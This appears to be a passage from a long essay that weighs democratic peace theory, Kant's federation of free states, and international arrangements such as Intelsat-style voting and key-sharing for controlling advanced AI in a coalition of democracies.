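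Gartzke and Weisiger themselves call any projection to a fully democratic world speculative. Even if they are right about the direction, universal democracy could still greatly reduce war. In the earlier model, if the risk between democracies rose from 0 to 0.5 by the time every state was a democracy, peace would not be universal, but the average risk would be far below today's 1.25 and most countries would be much safer.

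### Common enemies and dominant powers

During the Cold War, most democracies had the same enemy. In *Common Interests or Common Polities?*, Farber and Gowa (1995) divided the record into periods to see whether the democratic peace existed without a common enemy. They found no difference in war rates between pairs of democracies and other pairs, either before 1914 or between the world wars. Before 1914, serious disputes short of war were more common between democracies than between other pairs. The later version of their article concludes that violent disputes between democracies were relatively rare only during the Cold War. Farber and Gowa used alliances as a sign of common interests.

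The early periods are a weak test, because with so few democracies a study may find no significant difference even if democracy has a strong effect. Alliances also matched the pattern of disputes in only two of the three periods. And shared interests may come partly from shared democracy, in which case they are part of how democracy keeps the peace, not a rival explanation. Ray thinks the statistics and common sense count against the Cold War explanation, and Oneal and Russett found that the benefits of democracy weren't limited to the Cold War.

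France and Germany did not go back to preparing for war with each other after the Soviet Union collapsed. But the United States kept troops in Europe, so this case doesn't show whether democracy or American power kept the peace between them.

Sebastian Rosato argued in 2003 that American power explained the peace between democracies. He examined each step in the usual explanations and rejected them all. For instance, democracies had fought colonial wars against people who wanted self-government, and the United States had helped overthrow elected governments during the Cold War. He thought the peace after 1945 was mainly limited to western Europe and the Americas, and that it held there because the United States dominated both regions and had no interest in letting its allies fight.

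Kinsella (2005), in *No Rest for the Democratic Peace*, replied to Rosato that the theory concerns how democracies treat each other, so a democracy that conquers a colony may be violating its own principles without contradicting the theory. Slantchev, Alexandrova and Gartzke objected that Rosato's method required democracy to produce restraint every time, while the theory says only that it makes restraint more likely. A few leaders who ignored their voters don't disprove that, just as a few healthy smokers don't disprove that smoking is dangerous. The American operations against elected governments are harder to dismiss, because some of those governments, such as Allende's, were democracies.

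A broader version of the dominance argument covers other great powers. In *Great Powers, Hierarchy, and Endogenous Regimes*, McDonald (2015) argues that the peace since the First World War came from settlements that great powers imposed after major wars. These settlements created new states, decided which powers would lead them and influenced how they were governed. Democracy and peace would then have the same cause. West Germany, for example, became a democracy and stopped fighting France after the same occupation and under the same American protection.

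McDonald offers three kinds of evidence. First, the statistical link between democracy and peace varies greatly from one great-power order to the next. Second, this link breaks down when he changes the research design to fit his theory. Third, great powers tend to produce both peace and similar governments among the states they lead. According to the Strauss Center's *McDonald Takes on Democratic Peace Theory* (2015), he thinks earlier research relied on narrow periods and neglected the causes of democracy.

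By Imai and Lo's standard, dominance could explain the whole association between democracy and peace only if it were 47 times more prevalent in pairs of democracies than in other pairs. If 30 percent of pairs of democracies belonged to the same great power's order, only about 0.6 percent of other pairs could. That looks too low, since the Soviet Union led a bloc of autocracies and the United States protected several others. Dominance alone therefore probably can't explain the whole association, but it could explain some of the most important cases, such as peace between France and Germany.

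This is a serious problem for the AI argument even if dominance explains only part of the record. A coalition strong enough to turn every autocracy into a democracy would probably be strong enough to stop most of them from starting wars. It could disarm an aggressor, cut off its computing power or defend the country it attacked. If the aim is peace, the coalition might achieve it more easily by leaving governments in place and enforcing a ban on aggression, an arrangement similar to the deal Aschenbrenner proposes.

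Democracy might outlast the coalition's dominance, so the coalition could use its few years of superiority to create democracies that would keep the peace afterwards. That is a sensible plan if democracy itself causes peace. If McDonald is right, though, the peace would end when the coalition lost its superiority. For example, soon after Soviet power collapsed, Armenia and Azerbaijan fought a war over Nagorno-Karabakh that Moscow had previously been able to prevent.

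Nobody could easily tell which explanation was correct while the coalition remained dominant, because both predict peace. Evidence to decide between them would come only when the coalition weakened or its members quarrelled. A dominant coalition also wouldn't stop its own leading member from using force. The Soviet Union prevented wars among its allies in eastern Europe but invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

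### Markets

Rich countries with open markets might keep the peace whether or not they are democracies. Gartzke argued in 2007 that development makes conquest less profitable, because the wealth of a modern economy depends on skills and cooperation that an invader can't easily seize. Open financial markets also help, because a leader who makes a threat may frighten investors. A rival who sees the leader accept that loss learns that the threat is serious without having to fight. When Gartzke included development, financial openness and shared interests in a statistical model of conflict after 1950, democracy no longer had a significant effect.

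Dafoe argued in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace* (2011) that this finding depended on which years and communist countries dropped out of the sample, on regional controls, and on how Gartzke handled the passage of time. Democracy again predicted peace after he corrected these problems. Dafoe and Russett reached the same conclusion about a wider set of market theories in a 2013 chapter subtitled *The Evidence Still Says No*.

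Michael Mousseau made the related argument in 2013 that peace comes from economies in which people routinely make contracts with strangers and don't depend on family or patrons. His main measure of this is life insurance, since buyers must trust a company to pay after they die. Dafoe, Oneal and Russett found that more than 90 percent of the values for this measure were estimates that filled in missing data. They then tried 144 versions of the model, and democracy remained strongly associated with peace.

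Ray adds that countries with a lot of life insurance appear to have fought each other in both world wars. He also notes that democracy may itself encourage contracts. If it does, contracts are one way democracy produces peace, and a model that controls for them will understate democracy's effect.

The evidence suggests that democracy predicts peace better than markets do, but the two have usually gone together, and AI could separate them. A country whose data centers and robots produced nearly everything it needed would lose less by breaking off trade. Conquest might also become profitable again if an invader could capture the machines intact. There is no close precedent for a world of democracies that are mostly self-sufficient, and theorists who credit markets for peace would have good reason to worry about it.

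### Voters and autonomous weapons

One common explanation for the democratic peace is that voters bear the burdens of war and punish leaders who start unnecessary ones. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, could remove the most visible burden, the deaths of a country's own soldiers. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya did not need congressional approval under the War Powers Resolution, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties.

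Reducing the losses from war can also make disputes harder to settle, because slight overconfidence can then be enough to prevent a peaceful settlement. Suppose two democracies both claim a territory worth 100, and each believes it has a 55 percent chance of winning a war. If fighting would cause each of them losses worth 20, each expects a net gain of 35 from war, so any division that gives both at least 35 is better than fighting. Now suppose autonomous weapons reduce each side's losses to 2. Each then expects a net gain of 53, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

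AI might correct rival governments' overconfidence by giving both better forecasts. But a government would have to reveal its best weapons to prove how strong it was, and its rival could then prepare for them. Voters would still have reason to fear an autonomous war between equals, since it could harm them if either side attacked power stations or cities. Voters' restraint on their government would weaken most when a strong democracy confronted one too weak to hit back.

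Cost isn't the only reason voters hesitate to go to war. If it were, democracies should be peaceful toward everyone, but they have mainly avoided war with each other, as Tomz and Weeks (2013) point out in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*. In their survey experiments in the United States and Britain, people read about a country developing nuclear weapons and were less willing to support an attack if the country was a democracy. The main reasons were that a democracy seemed less threatening and that attacking it seemed more immoral. The expected cost of war mattered much less.

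If that is how voters think, autonomous weapons would leave their main reason for restraint in place. But respondents were comparing democracies with autocracies, which wouldn't exist in a wholly democratic world. Voters might start to distinguish proper democracies from dubious ones. Gartzke and Weisiger already see signs of a two-tier system, in which electing a government isn't enough for a country to count as liberal. A leader who wanted a war could also tell voters that the other country's elections were a sham.

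Voters also could not object to fighting they didn't know about. A government could use a swarm of small drones to sabotage a neighbour's factories without declaring war or calling for recruits, and it might deny responsibility. A legislature could require a public vote before any use of autonomous weapons abroad, as many constitutions do for declarations of war, but leaders have often avoided such rules by calling a war something else.

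The usual definition of war would also need to change. If two democracies' machines destroyed each other for years but killed few soldiers, the conflict would never reach the Correlates of War project's threshold for battle deaths. A researcher could then report that the democratic peace still held, even though both countries were being bombarded.

### Civil war

Democracies that are at peace with each other can still have civil wars. Sri Lanka held competitive elections during most of its civil war with the Tamil Tigers, which lasted from 1983 to 2009 and killed tens of thousands of people. Civil wars have been far more common than wars between states since 1945, so the more common kind of war could continue even if democracies never fought each other. Some civil wars also create new states with grievances against their neighbours. Yugoslavia's republics held their first multiparty elections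 in 1990, and several were at war the following year over where the new borders would run.

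## Kant's federation of free states as the end state

A wholly democratic world would still have disputes over rivers, borders or the safety of another country's AI, and its governments would need a way to settle them without fighting. The sixth step provides one in the federation of free states that the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). The work is written as a treaty. Its six preliminary articles are mostly prohibitions, such as bans on annexing other states and on borrowing to pay for foreign conflicts. Its three definitive articles set out the conditions for lasting peace.

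### The three definitive articles

The first definitive article requires every state to have a republican constitution. In a republic the citizens have to agree to a war, and they know they will fight in it, pay for it and repair the damage. But a ruler who treats the state as his property gives up none of his feasts and hunts when he declares war. Much of the modern argument that democracies avoid war because voters bear its burdens comes from this passage.

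In the second article, Kant argues that international law must be based on a federation of free states. He compares states to individuals in a state of nature, who have no government above them and threaten one another even when nobody is fighting. Unlike a peace treaty, which ends one war, the federation would aim to end all wars. It would not acquire power for itself or subject its members to common laws backed by force.

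The third article gives foreigners a narrow right to hospitality. A stranger may arrive in another country and try to trade or talk without meeting hostility, but the hosts may turn him away if that won't cause his death. Kant kept the right narrow because European traders had abused a broader one. In India, he writes, they brought in foreign troops under the pretext of setting up trading posts, and oppression, war and famine followed. He thought China and Japan had been wise to restrict such guests. An AI news service that a government has refused but cannot block is a little like a visitor who won't leave, though Kant was thinking of people and ships.

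### What Kant meant by a republic

Kant warns against confusing a republic with a democracy. He sorts states by who holds supreme power (one person, a few or everyone) and separately by how they govern. A state is republican if its executive is separate from its legislature and the people act through representatives. By "democracy" he means a system in which all citizens both make decisions and carry them out. The majority can then do what it likes to a single dissenter, so he calls this system a form of despotism. A modern state with an elected parliament and a separate executive would be a republic in his sense.

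Kant's idea of a republic is looser in some ways than the modern idea of a democracy. He thought a king could govern in a republican spirit, and he gave Frederick II of Prussia some credit for at least saying that he was the state's highest servant. He expected monarchies to become republics through gradual reform. In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), he denied the vote to servants and all women. An autocracy that set up independent courts and a real legislature might therefore come close to his standard before it held a free election in the modern sense.

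His standard is stricter in another way. If an elected president both made the laws and used AI to carry them out, Kant would call the government despotic, even if the election had been fair. V-Dem recorded a decline in the United States, where Congress restrained the president less. That decline concerns the separation of legislative and executive power, which Kant thought essential to a constitution.

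### One powerful republic at the center

Kant comes closest to the AI argument when he explains how the federation could begin. If by good fortune "a powerful and enlightened people" forms a republic, he writes, it can provide a "focus point" for other states. They join to secure their own freedom, and the federation gradually spreads. Amodei's coalition would also begin with a strong core and expand. But Kant's republic attracts others because, as a republic, it is inclined to peace. He doesn't suggest that it should reward states for joining or threaten those that stay out.

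Kant was probably thinking of France, and Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), thinks the passage takes a "rosy view" of French conquests in the revolutionary wars. French armies had already helped set up a sister republic in the Netherlands in January 1795, months before the essay appeared. In 1806 Napoleon, by then an emperor, turned that republic into a kingdom for his brother Louis. Within about a decade, France had gone from the center of a group of republics to the ruler of an empire. Its case may not be typical, because it was at war with much of Europe, but this is the outcome Kant feared.

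Kant thought that every state, or its ruler, would like to secure lasting peace by ruling the whole world as a "universal monarchy". He expected such an empire to become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy, because laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. He preferred a world of separate states, even without a federation to keep them from fighting. Shell (2005), in *Kant on Just War and 'Unjust Enemies'*, quotes a similar passage from Kant's book on religion, where he calls universal monarchy a "monster" that swallows its neighbours and then breaks up into smaller states, which start the process again. An essay on openDemocracy contrasts his plan with Dante's imperial one, since Kant feared that any single enforcer of peace would soon become a despot.

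Kant's prediction that a world empire would collapse was reassuring because it meant a world despotism couldn't last. AI could make that prediction wrong. Distant provinces were hard to govern in 1795 because orders took weeks to arrive and officials could ignore them. A government with automated police and instant translation might control every province equally well, in which case nothing in Kant's account would make it collapse.

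### Forcible interference and the "unjust enemy"

In the fifth preliminary article, Kant says that no state shall "forcibly interfere in the constitution and government of another state". He puts it among the three preliminary articles that states must obey at once, whatever the circumstances. He argues that a badly governed people sets a bad example, which injures nobody and may serve as a warning. He allows outsiders to help one side if a country has split into two states that each claim the whole. But until the split is complete, intervening violates the rights of a people struggling with its own troubles and makes every other state's independence less secure.

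The sixth article forbids methods that destroy the trust needed for a later peace, including assassination and inciting treason in an enemy state. Kant bans these even in wartime, so he would probably reject Amodei's proposal to help intelligence services disrupt autocracies from within during peacetime.

Kant's *Doctrine of Right* (*The Science of Right* in an older translation) leaves more room for force. Section 60 describes an "unjust enemy", a state that shows, in word or deed, that it follows a rule which would make peace impossible if everyone adopted it. Kant's example is breaking public treaties. Such conduct threatens every nation's freedom, so other states may unite to take away the offender's power to repeat it. They may not divide up its land, because its people keep their right to form a state.

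Translations differ on whether Kant allows the victors to impose a constitution. In Mary Gregor's widely used translation, the defeated people "can be made to adopt a new constitution" that discourages war. In William Hastie's older translation, adopting such a constitution is part of the right that the people cannot lose. Kant's German verb, *lassen*, can mean either "make" or "let". Gregor's reading would permit something like the American occupation of Japan, which produced a constitution renouncing war, while Hastie's would only require the victors to let the Japanese write one.

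Even on Gregor's reading, the passage wouldn't justify a campaign against autocracies in general. A government becomes an unjust enemy through its conduct toward other states, so a dictatorship that kept its treaties and oppressed only its own citizens would not qualify.

Kant can seem close to a pacifist in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, but Orend (1999) argues in *Kant's Just War Theory* that Kant believed in just wars. On this reading, states may defend their rights by force because they have no court to protect them. Orend finds *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) more somber and thinks it sets rules for the long period before a lasting peace. Shell also considers Kant less averse to force, and more willing to accept pre-emptive war, than his reputation suggests.

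In section 56, Kant says that a neighbour's alarming growth in power can justify an attack before the neighbour has done anything, as long as there is no common law between states. China could use that argument against a coalition that wants superiority. Kant had rejected the argument two years earlier, in an appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, because a state that announced such a policy would bring on the danger it feared. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been describing how lawless relations between states work. Either way, he gives the stronger side no special right to use its strength.

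Kant also considered the claim that force can be necessary to spread lawful government. Defenders of colonial conquest said that much of the earth would have stayed lawless without it. Kant replied that good purposes "cannot wash out the stain of injustice in the means employed".

### A league or a world federation

Scholars disagree about whether the federation was Kant's final goal. In one passage he says reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom, accept binding public laws, and form a "state of peoples" that would eventually include everyone. In the next sentence he says states don't want this, so only a "negative surrogate" is available, a growing federation that prevents war but could fail at any time.

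Doyle took the league to be Kant's actual proposal. In his 1983 article he described it as a nonaggression pact, perhaps with some collective security, and noted that Kant designed no organization to run it. This reading fits the modern research, because democracies have kept peace with each other without a common government. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in 1995 that Kant had contradicted himself. He reasoned that if individuals need a state with police to be secure, states need something similar, and he wanted to turn the United Nations into a democracy of world citizens with stronger powers of enforcement.

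Kleingeld argues that Kant wanted states to form a voluntary league first and later a world federation that can enforce its laws. Over time, arbitration and the absence of war would let states improve their own constitutions and come to agree on basic principles. Only then should they choose to form the federation. At one point Kant expected this to take thousands of years. By 1797 he thought complete success was impossible because the union would be too large to govern, though people still had a duty to get as close as they could.

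Some scholars reject this account. *In Defence of Kant's League of States* (2010) argues that a voluntary league is better in principle than a world state and is not just a stage on the way to one. Kleingeld also thinks Kant favoured a coercive federation in 1784 and later changed his mind, but *Kant's 'Bund'* (Katz, 2018) reads even the 1784 proposal as voluntary.

Kleingeld's most useful point for the AI argument is that Kant's case for forcing individuals into a state doesn't justify forcing states into a federation. Kant thinks individuals in a state of nature may force each other into a state, since even a bad state is better than no law at all. But states already have laws of their own. If they could force each other into a federation, the strongest would set the terms and might destroy freedoms that weaker states already had. Kleingeld extends this objection to well-meaning coercion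 of brutal dictatorships, because people may want to be rid of their despot without wanting to join the liberators' union. She contrasts this with a 1988 proposal by the philosopher Thomas Carson, who thought the great powers could agree on a world government and compel everyone else to accept it.

A purely voluntary league may also be useless. In 1800 the writer Friedrich Gentz objected that states keep a free treaty only until one of them has both the will and the power to break it. The League of Nations later seemed to prove him right when Japan, Germany and Italy left it in the 1930s. Kleingeld replies that a permanent arbitration body can still prevent or shorten some wars, even if it can't stop a determined aggressor. That seems right, but a member with far stronger AI than the rest would have the power Gentz worried about.

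Habermas later gave up the idea of a world state because he thought the world's people would never share the sense of identity it needs. He proposed instead that national and international bodies make binding rules on global matters through democratic discussion. Kleingeld thinks Habermas ruled out a world state too early, since people's loyalties might change.

On Kleingeld's reading, Kant would have thought the federation necessary even in a world of peaceful republics. Peace that rests only on self-interest can fail when interests change. And even fair-minded people can disagree about what justice requires, so they need a judge with authority over both sides. Suppose one democracy wants to run an AI system that its neighbour honestly believes is unsafe. Neither wants war, but the neighbour can't safely wait to find out who is right. Kant's arguments therefore support treating the sixth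 step as a condition for secure peace, although the democratic peace has so far lasted without it.

### How an AI coalition differs from Kant's federation

Amodei's coalition shares Kant's idea of a growing union, but it works differently on almost every other point.

| | Kant's federation | Amodei's coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | States join freely, as equals | States may refuse, but face isolation and a superior military |
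| Equality | No member has authority over another | One country and its companies control the strongest AI |
| Coercive power | None over members | The leaders can cut off chips and models |
| Exit | Any member can leave at any time | Members can leave, but may lose AI that their hospitals and armies use |
| Interference | Kant forbids it | Members must reject AI repression, and agents disrupt autocracies outside |

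Kant describes his congress of states as one that its members can dissolve at any time, unlike the United States, whose constitution he considered indissoluble. His model was the diplomacy at The Hague in the early eighteenth century, where even small republics brought their complaints. If members of an AI-empowered coalition can't collect taxes without the leader's servers, they have much less freedom to leave, even if the treaty lets them leave at any time.

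In Kleingeld's account, consent and agreement on principles come first and the power to enforce laws comes last. The coalition would also reverse this order, starting with overwhelming power and hoping to earn consent later. Its supporters could fairly argue for hurrying because powerful AI may arrive within a few years, whereas Kant could allow thousands, but this urgency wouldn't make the result Kantian.

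### The league of democracies of the 2000s

In 2006 the Princeton Project on National Security, led by G. John Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter, proposed a body of this kind called a Concert of Democracies. Members would promise not to use force against each other, to hold regular free elections and to protect civil rights through independent courts. If the United Nations could not be reformed, the concert could authorize military action by a supermajority vote. Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay made a similar proposal, and Senator John McCain called for a "League of Democracies" during his unsuccessful 2008 presidential campaign.

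The concert would have put much of Kant's first two definitive articles into a treaty, but it would also have let its members approve wars against outsiders. Kant allowed alliances for common defence but not for aggression. Critics such as the political scientist Charles Kupchan thought a league of democracies would alienate China and Russia, whose help democracies needed, and that its members would rarely agree. In 2003, for example, France and Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq while Britain and Spain backed the United States, so the concert would probably have been as divided as the Security Council.

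Nobody created the concert. The nearest existing body is the Community of Democracies, whose founding declaration more than a hundred governments signed in 2000. It cannot compel anyone, and several of its first signatories were hardly democratic. An AI coalition would offer its members something more valuable, but that would also make it more tempting to admit useful autocracies, as Pax Silica has done.

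### How members could guarantee each other's democracy

If the main threat to a democratic world is that its members cease to be democracies, they might promise to defend each other's constitutions. Kant's *Doctrine of Right* can be read for or against such a promise. Section 54 keeps the federation out of its members' internal disputes, but section 59 lets states form alliances against "internal attacks" as well as external ones, which might cover helping an elected government against a coup.

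West African states did something close to this in 2017. Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled the Gambia for 22 years, lost an election to Adama Barrow and refused to leave. Troops from ECOWAS, the region's economic community, most of them Senegalese, crossed the border in January, and Jammeh flew into exile within days. The guarantee worked partly because Gambians had already chosen their president, so the neighbours only had to enforce the result, and partly because the Gambia is tiny and almost surrounded by Senegal. When soldiers overthrew the president of Niger in 2023, ECOWAS threatened to intervene but didn't. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso, all under military rule, then left the organization.

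A state can also use its guarantee of another country's constitution as an excuse to invade. In a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey promised to uphold the constitution of newly independent Cyprus, and each reserved the right to act alone if the three couldn't agree. After Greece's military rulers backed a coup there in 1974, Turkey invaded, citing the treaty. It never restored the constitution, and its troops still control the north of the island.

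The US Constitution also guarantees every state "a Republican Form of Government". After the Civil War, Congress used military rule to make the southern states let Black men vote. Federal troops stopped protecting the resulting state governments in 1877, and over the following decades southern states took the vote away from most Black citizens, who didn't regain it until the 1960s. The guarantee stayed in the Constitution throughout, but the federal government had stopped enforcing it.

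These cases suggest some rules for a democratic federation. It could limit the guarantee to clear events, such as a president's refusal to leave after losing an election, and let judges from several countries decide whether one had occurred. Neither the accused government nor its closest allies should have a vote, since Poland protected Hungary in the EU for years. Any troops should come from several countries and leave by a fixed date.

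A guarantee of this kind protects small democracies fairly well, but it would do almost nothing if the strongest member, whose failure would be the most dangerous, stopped being a democracy. America's allies could not send soldiers to Washington the way the Gambia's neighbours could send them to Banjul. They also couldn't threaten to withhold advanced AI, because the United States would be the one supplying it.

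### Who would restrain the holder of the strongest AI

Kant claimed that even "a nation of devils" could set up a good state if they were intelligent. He wanted a constitution that set selfish people against each other so that their efforts cancelled out. This works only if none of them is much stronger than the rest. If one member of a federation had AI that could defeat all the others, the others would have no way to restrain that member.

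Democracies can't count on each other's good intentions. In January 2025, shortly before returning to the presidency, Donald Trump declined to rule out using military force to take control of Greenland, a territory of Denmark, which is a democracy and a US ally. He ruled out force a year later, after also threatening tariffs on several European countries. The United States and Denmark did not fight, but Danish officials had to plan for a dispute with the country that guaranteed their security.

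The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that a dominant power would eventually have to accept restraint. He wrote that people and states want others to recognize them as equals and will fight for it. As weapons become more destructive and spread to more countries, even great powers can't protect themselves from those they refuse to recognize as equals. He expected this to produce a world state within one or two centuries, with a common authority over organized violence, though countries might keep their own armies. Wendt also thought a world empire would be unstable, because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition.

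Advanced AI might stop this process. In Wendt's theory, great powers grant weaker states recognition because those states can hurt them. If the leading country could intercept missiles, detect plots and suppress revolts, it could refuse recognition indefinitely. His theory would then be a reason to keep the AI lead small, but the coalition wants a large one.

In *Bounding Power* (2007), Daniel Deudney looks for an arrangement with neither anarchy nor a single ruler. His main example is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War. The states gave up independent foreign policies but kept their own militias, and the federal government had only a small army, so each part could check the others. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons now need similar restraints, because they can destroy any place on earth within hours. The American arrangement ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people,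 but it had lasted for seventy years without one state ruling the rest.

For AI, mutual restraint would mean that several members could each run systems near the frontier, or that all of them depended on parts that others controlled. The allies already have some control through Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories, but it works slowly. Denying the leader new machines would limit the chips it could make in future years without shutting down its existing data centers.

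AI hardware may also alarm rivals more than the kinds of power Kant knew. He thought other states would treat a state's hoard of money as a threat and attack first, except that they couldn't easily tell how large it was. Satellite images now show roughly how large a data center is. Inspectors could use the same images to check that no member was building more than its share.

### Joint AI projects and who controls them

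Some recent proposals would have countries build advanced AI together, so that no single government owned it. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a plan for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Each CERN member state, whether Germany or Slovakia, has one vote on the governing council, which is close to Kant's equality of states. But CERN does no military work and publishes its results, and a project to build the world's most powerful AI probably couldn't safely rule out military work or publish its results. The United States is also unlikely to hand its lead to a council where it has one vote among many.

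In March of that year William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, suggested Intelsat as a different precedent. The United States and its allies set up this international organization in 1964 to run communications satellites. At first the United States had 61 percent of the votes, western Europe had 30.5 percent, and Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 percent between them. Important decisions needed the largest member's votes plus at least another 12.5 percentage points, or 73.5 percent in total. The United States could therefore block any important decision, but it needed some European support to pass one, because its votes and those of Canada, Japan and Australia came to only 69.5 percent.

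A new agreement in 1973 reduced American control of Intelsat. It capped each member at 40 percent of the board's votes. A major decision could pass with two-thirds of the votes, or with the support of all but three board members, whatever share of the votes those three held. The United States could therefore no longer block a decision that nearly everyone else wanted. Intelsat is good evidence that a country with a large technological lead will sometimes accept shared control and later give up more of it. But Intelsat's satellites carried telephone calls and television, and the United States kept its military satellites outside the organization. The Soviet Union set up a rival network.

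Voting rules also matter only if the leader obeys them, and cryptography could help enforce them. A joint project could encrypt its model and divide the key among ten governments, so that any seven could unlock the model together but six could learn nothing about the key from their shares. Suppose the leading government wanted to use the model for a coup, and each of the other nine had an independent 10 percent chance of agreeing. The leader would need six of them to agree, and the chance of that would be about 1 in 16,000. If the use were legitimate and each ally had a 90 percent chance of approving it, the leader would fail to get permission less than 1 percent of the time.

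The numbers depend on the allies deciding independently. If all nine relied on the leader for their defence and would give in together one time in ten, the chance of abuse would be 10 percent. The key also protects the model only while the model is locked. Once the model is running, an ordinary computer has to hold it in usable form, so soldiers from the host country could seize the building and keep it running.

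Engineers have suggested chips that stop working unless they receive regular licences signed by several countries. The leader could try to modify the chips, but that might take months. The other members would need a way to respond in that time, such as AI of their own. They would no longer have that AI if they had given up their separate programs for the project to avoid a dangerous race.
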